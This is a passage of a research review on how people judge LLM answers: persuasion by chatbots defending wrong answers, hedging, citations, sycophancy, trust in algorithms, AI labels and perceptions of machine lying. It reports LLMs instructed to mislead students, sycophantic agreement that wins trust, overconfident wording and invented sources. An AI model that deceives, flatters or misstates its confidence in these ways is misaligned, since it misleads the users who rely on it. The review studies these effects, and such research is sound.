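Students without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the LLM persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it defended the right answer, but 48% when it defended the wrong one. Yet in the fifth conversation, students who had talked to the unhelpful LLM followed it as readily as the others did. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

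This resistance gave the LLM a truth advantage. The first two experiments had found no such advantage in their planned tests, which used the fifth conversation. The researchers later combined all four experiments, using only conversations in which the advisor's record could not explain the difference:

| Conversations in which the two disagreed | Persuaded by the right answer | Persuaded by the wrong answer |
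|---|---|---|
| First, LLM | 82% | 60% |
| Fifth, LLM (experiments 1, 2 and 4) | 81% | 78% |
| Fifth, GPT-5 only (experiment 4) | 78% | 63% |
| Fifth, human advisor (experiment 4) | 65% | 33% |

The results differ mainly because people's confidence differed. They felt confident in the first conversation, but were close to guessing in the fifth conversation of the first two experiments. The researchers estimate that the LLM's truth advantage is about 1 percentage point for someone who is 50% confident and 17 points for someone who is 90% confident. Confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade, but made less difference to people who were wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject would therefore be almost as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one.

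Hints produced no truth advantage, so the advantage seems to depend on hearing the argument. Part of it may come from LLMs abandoning wrong answers. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did this in 8% of the conversations where they were supposed to defend a wrong answer, but abandoned a right answer only once in 1,467 conversations. GPT-4.5 abandoned its answer especially often on the sourdough question, where the arithmetic is easy to check. Leaving out such conversations makes the overall truth advantage slightly smaller and no longer quite significant (p = 0.053). But leaving them out may also remove people who argued well enough to make the LLM abandon its answer, so the true effect could be larger.

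An LLM may also argue better for the answer it would normally give. That answer was nearly always right in these experiments, so they can't show whether the truth would still have an advantage if a developer had trained the model to treat something false as true.

The human advisors provide a rare comparison between lies and errors. In the fifth conversation, they persuaded 43% of people when defending a wrong answer they had originally chosen, but only 26% when defending one they had rejected. People may find it hard to argue for something they think is false, although the statistical evidence for the underlying pattern is borderline (p = 0.051).

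### Mistaken or misleading?

Even students who realised that the LLM was unreliable couldn't tell why. After the first experiment, they rated how often the advisor had been wrong, how likely it was that it had made mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The ratings ran from 1 to 7:

| | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
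| It made mistakes | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Someone instructed it to mislead | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The first row shows that students with feedback had a good idea of the advisor's record. But as the record got worse, they became more inclined to believe both explanations, although only the second was true. The consent form had warned them that the study involved some deception, so users of an ordinary chatbot might suspect deception even less.

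Four wrong answers alone can't show whether an advisor is ignorant or deceptive. Suppose a student begins by thinking there is a 40% chance that the advisor is ignorant and a 5% chance that it knows the answers and is trying to mislead. An advisor who guesses between two options gets four wrong in a row one time in 16, while a deceiver who lies every time always does. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of four wrong answers gives 0.40 × 1/16 = 0.025 for ignorance and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for deception, so deception is now twice as likely. But most people get these questions wrong, so an ignorant advisor might miss three in four. The chance that it gets all four wrong is then about 32%, and ignorance is still about two and a half times as likely as deception.

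If the advisor is ignorant, people can ask it about something else, but if it is working against them, they should doubt its answers on every subject where its aims conflict with theirs.

Students without feedback were somewhat suspicious. In the third experiment, those who talked to the unhelpful LLM rated it as more deceptive than the helpful one, but they didn't rate it as being wrong more often. They didn't act on their suspicion in the fifth conversation.

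All these participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The students in the first three experiments came from a single American university, and all the older adults in the fourth received feedback. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, and both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are well behind today's models, which might be more persuasive or mislead less readily. The results are strongest as evidence of how people handle hard factual questions when they can't check the answers.

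### Too little change, even with feedback

Other recent experiments suggest that people who do see an AI system's mistakes adjust too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

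If the tool would keep succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it was worth 50 cents times that rate:

| Errors in ten attempts | Average value of using the tool | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

As errors increased, the tool's value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People undervalued the most reliable tool far more than the others. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and might have doubted they could do it well.

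Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple tasks seems unpredictable. Bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a survey, people's expectations of AI fell slightly more after easy errors. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, what people said about the AI system did not quite match what they did with it.

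*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a similar under-reaction among 240 people who worked with AI on several kinds of tasks and received feedback. They changed their beliefs about its accuracy less than they would have under Bayes' rule. They also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to an unrelated one, and delegated more work to it when they thought it was accurate. Someone impressed by a chatbot's recipes might therefore rely on it too much for tax advice.

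People also make this mistake with advisors other than AI. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* describes an experiment in which people learned about several kinds of advisor from feedback. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51% on average, but they would have gained more by weighing it optimally.

An average can also hide large differences between people, some of whom never change their minds while others learn fast. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues that researchers should model these differences. It also cites Lu and Yin, who found that people who get little feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can make them rely on an AI system too much or too little.

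After a single AI recommendation, people can revise their estimates in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't predict. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, then see an AI system's verdict and revise their estimate, 160 times. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and says "under 21". By Bayes' rule, someone who was 95% sure that the person was over 21 should drop by 12 points, to 83%, while someone who was 60% sure should drop by 33 points, to 27%. Participants instead revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of.

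Kovach and colleagues found this pattern whether or not they had told people how accurate the AI was, and also when they analyzed different rounds separately. The pattern is compatible with the finding by Jones and colleagues that confident people switch answers less often, because someone can become much less sure of an answer and still prefer it.

Any level of trust can lead people to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment with an LLM assistant in which users with low trust had an under-reliance rate of 65.1% and users with high trust had an over-reliance rate of 56.4%. Under-reliance fell to 44.4% when the assistant gave low-trust users reasons for its answer, and over-reliance fell to 42.4% when it gave high-trust users reasons for a different answer.

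## What in an AI system's answer makes people believe it?

People who never learn whether an AI system was right can judge it only by its answers. An answer's length, how confident it sounds, and whether it gives reasons, cites sources or agrees with the user can all change what people believe. But a feature helps people judge whether an answer is right only if it differs between right and wrong answers.

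### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers treat the probability of the option it picks as its internal confidence, which users normally don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this number with readers' estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct, and with whether it was correct.

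In their first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and explanation for each, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia.

The researchers used two scores, calibration error and discrimination. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by estimated probability, compared each group's average estimate with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the differences. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone who guesses at random.

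Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right:

| Who estimates | Estimate | Number of answers | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0 |
| Model | 50% | 50 | 25 (50%) | 0 |
| Reader | 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| Reader | 80% | 40 | 25 (62.5%) | 17.5 points |

The reader's calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 16 points. The model's is zero, so the gap is 16 points. The reader is also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.57 compared with the model's 0.74 (counting ties as half).

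The real results look similar for exam questions:

| | GPT-3.5, exams | PaLM 2, exams | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, readers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, readers with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

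Readers overestimated the models' accuracy on exam questions, but the calibration gap was small for trivia. The choice of questions may also exaggerate people's overconfidence. The researchers chose questions from across the models' confidence levels, so many were hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment right, but 85% in a larger sample, so a reader who expected 85% would have seemed overconfident only in the experiment. Readers' poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't depend on how high their estimates are overall.

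The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment, in which 179 people read explanations the models had written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The researchers then kept only the estimates where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" counted as a match when that confidence was 65% or lower.

No participant used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error averaged 0.20 and their discrimination 0.65 across all the cut-offs tried, both still better than with the default explanations.

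Matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people only if they can find a better one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

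### Hedging

Small changes in an answer's wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this in a simulated trivia game, without real chatbot answers. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

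In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding hedges to real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI answers. The other three saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong. For two of these three groups, the researchers hedged half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). They chose these answers at random, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong.

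| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reliably reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups differed reliably from each other only in their willingness to use the system, which was lower with first-person hedges, so these results don't establish that first-person wording works better.

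Random hedges could help because people relied on the AI too much. 93% of people without AI answers searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people searched after 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Hedging right answers also does some harm. In the first-person group, people were correct on 52% of questions when a wrong AI answer had a hedge and on 44% when it didn't. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered the figure from 92% to 89%. If these differences held elsewhere, random first-person hedges would help only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time:

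8.4 × (1 − p) > 3.0 × p, so p < 0.74

Here p is the AI's accuracy, and 8.4 and 3.0 are the gain and loss in percentage points before rounding. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that random hedging would make people less accurate if the AI were usually right.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether it matters which answers an AI hedges. Their study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who could see the target pattern told GPT-4.1 which piece to place, for example "the pink spiral piece", but couldn't see which one it chose. The researchers showed 210 people these exchanges, with different versions of the AI's message, and asked whether they would accept each move or do something else, such as undo it.

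| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The original messages didn't help people spot mistakes, because the AI often only repeated the instruction. A precise description helped because people could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, but the researchers needed the correct answers to know where to put them. When the researchers placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty instead, people rejected many more right moves than with the description alone, but only a few more wrong ones.

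The problem was that, on the moves in this study, GPT-4.1's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right choices from wrong ones. In other tests by Poelitz and colleagues, adding similar-looking pieces caused GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 to make many more errors but barely raised their reported uncertainty. The models tended to choose a lookalike with confidence. They also seldom asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

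More detail about an AI's uncertainty does not always change how people respond to its answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 out of 7, against 5.6). But there was no reliable difference in their confidence, or in how much they said they relied on the AI, whether they saw an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with 192 people and hard medical questions, how finely an LLM broke down its uncertainty did affect both how far people relied on it and how they checked its answers.

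Access to an AI's answer can also make people less cautious about their own knowledge. In two experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. Those who could ask an AI declined much less often, although they were just as free to decline. In another experiment, AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence.

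### Reasons and sources

LLMs usually give reasons for an answer without being asked. In principle, bad reasons could expose a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing 308 people prepared answers, some right and some wrong, to hard factual questions. The answers were presented as coming from a fictional LLM called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources.

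| People who gave Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

(People followed bare answers more often when they were wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, but about two-thirds still followed wrong answers that came with sources. Both also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When the AI system was right, people said they would ask one after 71% of answers with neither, 34% of answers with sources and 28% of answers with an explanation.

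Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

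People opened at least one source for only 22 to 28% of the answers that included sources. In the earlier medical experiment, people clicked a link for roughly a third of answers but said they had drawn on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have read only the titles. One participant wrote that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer."

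The sources for Theta's answers were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an LLM invents sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites a case study in which ChatGPT made up medical sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) comes closer to testing bad citations by including random ones in some answers. Of the 197 people who saw answers with citations, 42% checked at least one. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

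People who checked citations trusted the answers less. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or checked because they were already suspicious. Either way, someone who doesn't check can't tell whether a citation supports the answer.

### Agreement and flattery

Researchers have measured the effects of sycophancy mostly by asking people how much they trust a model, which doesn't show whether they follow its advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with a hypothetical chat and one with a live chat. People rated a sycophantic model as more capable and more moral, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other experiments in which agreeable models made people more certain of their views. People also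 rated these models as less biased, although a model that adjusts its answers to each user's opinion is biased towards that user.

An AI system that agrees with people can lose their trust if it also flatters them. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested this in an experiment with 224 people, varying whether an LLM complimented them and whether it agreed with their opinions. Agreement raised trust when the LLM's tone was neutral, but when it complimented people, agreement made it seem less authentic and lowered their trust. People may therefore find it harder to recognise sycophancy in a chatbot that quietly adopts their views than in one that also praises them.

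A simple calculation shows how much sycophancy should reduce the value of agreement. Suppose a user is 60% sure of the answer to a two-option question and asks a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, independently of the user. If it agrees, the user should become 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 86% sure. Now suppose the chatbot simply repeats the user's opinion half the time and otherwise answers as before. It would agree with the user 90% of the time when the user is right and 60% when the user is wrong, so its agreement should raise the user's confidence only to

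(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 69%

If the chatbot always agreed, its agreement would be worthless, and the user should stay at 60%.

In this example, the chatbot disagrees only when it answers independently, so its disagreement should lower the user's confidence to 27% whether or not the chatbot is sometimes sycophantic. But if people trust agreeable models more, they may discount the answers that could correct their mistakes.

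### Which features could become useful

Confidence wording is the most promising feature, because readers already respond to it and models can often predict, to some extent, when they are likely to be wrong. At present, their wording can hide this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a training method that made models' hedges match their uncertainty more closely. Developers also need to know how people interpret different phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a dataset built for this purpose, in which an LLM wrote the same answer at several levels of confidence and people annotated the results.

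Such training works only where the model can recognise its likely mistakes. GPT-4.1 couldn't do so in the puzzle study, so better wording alone would not have helped. The training may also conflict with what users like. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may sound too convincing partly because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Users were less willing to return to a system that hedged in the first person and more willing to return to a sycophantic one, so a developer that wants to keep its users has some reason not to fix overconfident wording or sycophancy.

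Citations could help readers judge an answer if models gave only sources that support their claims. Explanations could help if they contained details that readers could check. But training models to give more polished explanations could do harm if it removed contradictions without making the answers more accurate, because readers would lose one of the few clues to errors that explanations now give them. A model's agreement with a user would be informative if the model reached its answer independently of the user's opinion.

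Length and compliments are much less promising signs of whether an answer is right. A right answer may need one word or several pages, depending on the question, so a reader can't tell whether a long answer reflects confidence or a complicated subject. A compliment is about the user and gives no information about the answer's accuracy.

All this training would mainly help people notice errors rather than deception, because a model trying to mislead can also write "I'm certain", give a consistent explanation and leave out inconvenient sources.

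## Do people believe a machine differently from a person, and do they think it can lie?

People may believe an answer more or less depending on whether they think a person or a machine gave it. Researchers measure this effect by showing everyone the same message and changing only the stated source, so differences in length or wording can't explain the result.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged 415 people's guesses. (The person weighed 164 pounds.)

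People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, but only 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end up at 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and at 149 if they thought it came from people. People's confidence in their guesses also rose more when they thought an algorithm had given the advice, by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with 4.5.

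Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the chart positions of songs, and when they predicted how much one stranger would like another as a romantic partner. But when Logg and colleagues asked 199 other researchers to predict the result of the romance experiment, the researchers expected people to rely more on the human advice.

### Why people avoid an algorithm they have seen fail

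The researchers' prediction matched a well-known earlier finding. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as university admissions officers and forecast how past business students had ranked in their class, from 0 to 100. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the paid round, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the students' actual results, a second made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own.

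The model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 23 points compared with 27 in the group that saw both sets of forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat them. They were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves.

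Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, and in a different task where the model's errors were about half as large as people's. (In one of the four studies that tested this, the effect was not statistically reliable among participants who had seen the model win.)

Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster, although other researchers often cite these results as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Both sets of experiments are compatible with the same pattern, in which people tend to start out willing to follow an algorithm, then lose confidence in it quickly when they see it fail. LLM advisors show a similar pattern. Feedback revealing two mistakes in four answers removed most of GPT-5's advantage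 over human advisors.

People's attachment to their own judgement also affects how readily they rely on an algorithm. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose between the model and themselves, whereas Logg and colleagues usually compared two outside advisors. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm was weaker. It was also weaker among national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

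### When people prefer the machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes that people prefer AI to a human only when they think that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated the task in each study on both points. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, for example, or estimating when an artist made a painting.

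When both conditions were met, people slightly preferred AI (d = 0.27, in standard deviations). Otherwise they preferred humans, by a wider margin (d = −0.50). If one person rated an AI system and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

This explanation fits most of the earlier results. Watching a model make mistakes makes it seem less capable. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, as we would expect if a machine has to seem better than a person to be chosen. The romance experiment fits less well, because predicting whether two people will like each other seems to call for personal knowledge, yet people gave the algorithm's advice more weight.

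Because the coders rated the tasks rather than each participant's beliefs, the meta-analysis can't show that persuading someone of an AI system's ability would make them prefer it. It also found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour. A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing rapidly, and is often a product of how researchers study it.

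### ChatGPT, fellow students and experts

Much of the early research was about formulas that produce forecasts, but Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, tested reliance on a chatbot. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. People wrote some of the articles, GPT-2 (an early language model) wrote others, and the rest began with human writing and ended with GPT-2's. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, then saw someone else's estimate and could revise their own.

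In the table, accuracy is 100% minus the average distance between the advice and the correct percentage. Answering "50%" every time would score about 60%.

| Source of advice | Year | Weight on advice | Accuracy of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.59 | 72% |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.33 | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.51 | 72% |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 | 72% |
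| Linguistics experts | 2025 | 0.55 | 69% |

Students gave ChatGPT's advice much more weight than other students' advice, although it was only slightly more accurate. In 2025, they gave the most weight to the experts' advice, which was the least accurate. The experts, unlike the students, earned nothing extra for accuracy, so the table is not a fair test of their skill. The students never learned the correct percentages during the task, so they had to rely largely on what they already thought of each source.

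Fu and Hanaki suggest that students relied less on ChatGPT in 2025 because beliefs about its ability to detect AI writing had changed. However, different students took part that year, and Fu and Hanaki had moved the questions about students' beliefs to before the task.

The experiment also differs from Logg and colleagues' because the sources gave real advice, which varied between them. Students may have assumed that ChatGPT is especially good at recognising AI writing, so their reliance on it here doesn't show that they would trust it to judge whether a news story is true.

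### What an AI label does to a claim

Joy Buchanan and Will Hickman paid people to judge whether paragraphs contained errors, in an experiment described in Economist Writing Every Day's *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (2023). Participants could also buy a fact-check, which guaranteed them a bonus, though a smaller one. The researchers told some participants whether a person or ChatGPT had written each paragraph, and asked others to guess.

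People who had to guess whether a person or ChatGPT had written a paragraph trusted it more when they thought a person had. People who were told who wrote it were equally sceptical of paragraphs by either. Those who guessed may have attributed paragraphs to ChatGPT because they already doubted them. People who were told the author also bought more fact-checks than those who had to guess. Buchanan suggests that even being told that a person wrote a paragraph may have made people suspicious.

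*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label changes how much a message persuades people. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a short argument about one of four policy issues, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all the arguments, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and didn't name an author to the third.

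Agreement with the message's position rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The table shows how the AI label changed that effect:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| AI label against no label | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| AI label against human label, among people who believed the label | −1.8 | −3.7 to 0.1 |

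None of these differences is statistically reliable, but the first interval is compatible with an AI label reducing persuasion by almost 3 points, or nearly a third. Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label more relevant to policy, because most proposed laws would require labels only on AI content. The data make a large effect of the AI label unlikely in that comparison.

The labels also had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, 92% of participants believed the label they saw, so people hadn't simply ignored the labels. Older people did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

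Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, used accurate and logical arguments, and chose issues on which few people hold strong views. A plain "AI-generated" label on an emotional or dubious message might have a different effect.

In another set of experiments, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek showed people arguments against their own views, such as a case against vaccination for someone in favour of it. Everyone read the same argument, but some thought a person had written it and others thought an AI system had. Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that those who thought it came from AI were more open to it, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile towards the other side.

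AI had no similar advantage in *AI talking science*, in which Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 1,059 people information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. People rated a scientist as more trustworthy than a chatbot, and the scientist's information as more credible. The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more because machines seem free of personal bias, an assumption that psychologists call the machine heuristic. A scientist has obvious expertise in the subject, unlike an anonymous person on the other side of a political argument.

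### Why a label can change ratings but not beliefs

The 2024 review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people thought an adviser was less competent when they learned it was an AI system. But they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use or share it.

One reason may be that readers judge an argument mainly by its content. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 10 points, 8 because of its arguments and 2 because readers respect the author. If an AI label halves that respect, readers will rate the author much lower, but the message will still raise support by 9 points. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment could not reliably detect a one-point difference.

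This could also explain why the label mattered in the weight-guessing experiment. The advice there was a single number with no reasons, so people had little to judge it by except its source. Trust in a chatbot may therefore depend more on its reputation when it gives only an answer than when it gives an explanation. None of these experiments tested this by adding or removing reasons while keeping the label the same.

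A label can also have opposite effects that cancel out. People may think an AI system knows less than an expert but is less biased, or that it understands people poorly but has read more. The net effect would then depend on the subject and on which human the system is compared with.

Labelling a message as AI-written sometimes makes it less persuasive. The same review describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they attributed to a human expert. In another experiment, people liked vaccine messages less when they thought the messages came from AI rather than health authorities. But when researchers tailored messages to each reader's personality, revealing that AI had written them made little difference.

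### Can a machine lie?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system has the beliefs and intentions that lying requires, but other people seem willing to call a machine a liar. In 2021, the philosopher Markus Kneer asked people to judge descriptions of robots and humans trying to deceive someone. Participants were willing to say that a robot intended to deceive. They called its statement a lie about as readily as a human's, and blamed the robot and the human to a similar extent.

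Judging a described case is easier than recognising deception in a conversation, because the description supplies the facts. A chatbot user has to notice that something is wrong, then decide whether it was a mistake. In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied people who had already noticed a problem. They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive answers, and interviewed 12 of them.

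Zhan and colleagues called any false or misleading answer from ChatGPT "deceptive", regardless of intent. The most common complaints were that answers were too simple (54%) or out of date (42%). Many of these answers were probably errors. The survey left out people who had never noticed a deceptive answer, so it can't show how common such answers are.

About 50% of the users held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading answers, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% blamed users. These figures don't show how many people thought ChatGPT had lied, because someone can hold a machine responsible without thinking it meant any harm, just as they might hold faulty brakes responsible for a crash.

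Half of the interviewees offered an explanation for ChatGPT's false answers, and the others weren't sure. Three thought it tries to produce something that sounds right whether or not it is, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. Others suggested that it misunderstands words in the question or has learned from incorrect information. None of the explanations that Zhan and colleagues report involves a wish to mislead.

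After a deceptive answer from ChatGPT, 54% of people in the survey kept using it as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Eight of the interviewees said they had cut back on using it for the task in question. Most interviewees decided whether to check an answer based on how much was at stake. One, a solicitor, said he checked almost everything, but admitted that on unfamiliar subjects "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth."

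### Does a machine without motives escape suspicion?

If people think of a chatbot as a tool that wants nothing, they may be slower to suspect it of deception. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a salesperson wants to mislead them, but only a 2% chance that a chatbot does. Suppose also that a source that wants to mislead makes a false claim half the time, while an honest one makes one 5% of the time. After catching one false claim, the listener should think there is about a 71% chance that the salesperson wants to mislead them, but only about a 17% chance that the chatbot does.

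| Chance that the source wants to mislead | Salesperson | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 2% |
| After one false claim | 71% | 17% |
| After two false claims | 96% | 67% |

After one false claim, the listener should think the salesperson is probably deceptive but the chatbot has probably made a mistake. After a second false claim, deception becomes the more likely explanation for the chatbot too. Being slower to suspect the chatbot is reasonable if chatbots set out to mislead people less often than salespeople do, but it makes the listener easier to deceive if a company has instructed the chatbot to mislead people.

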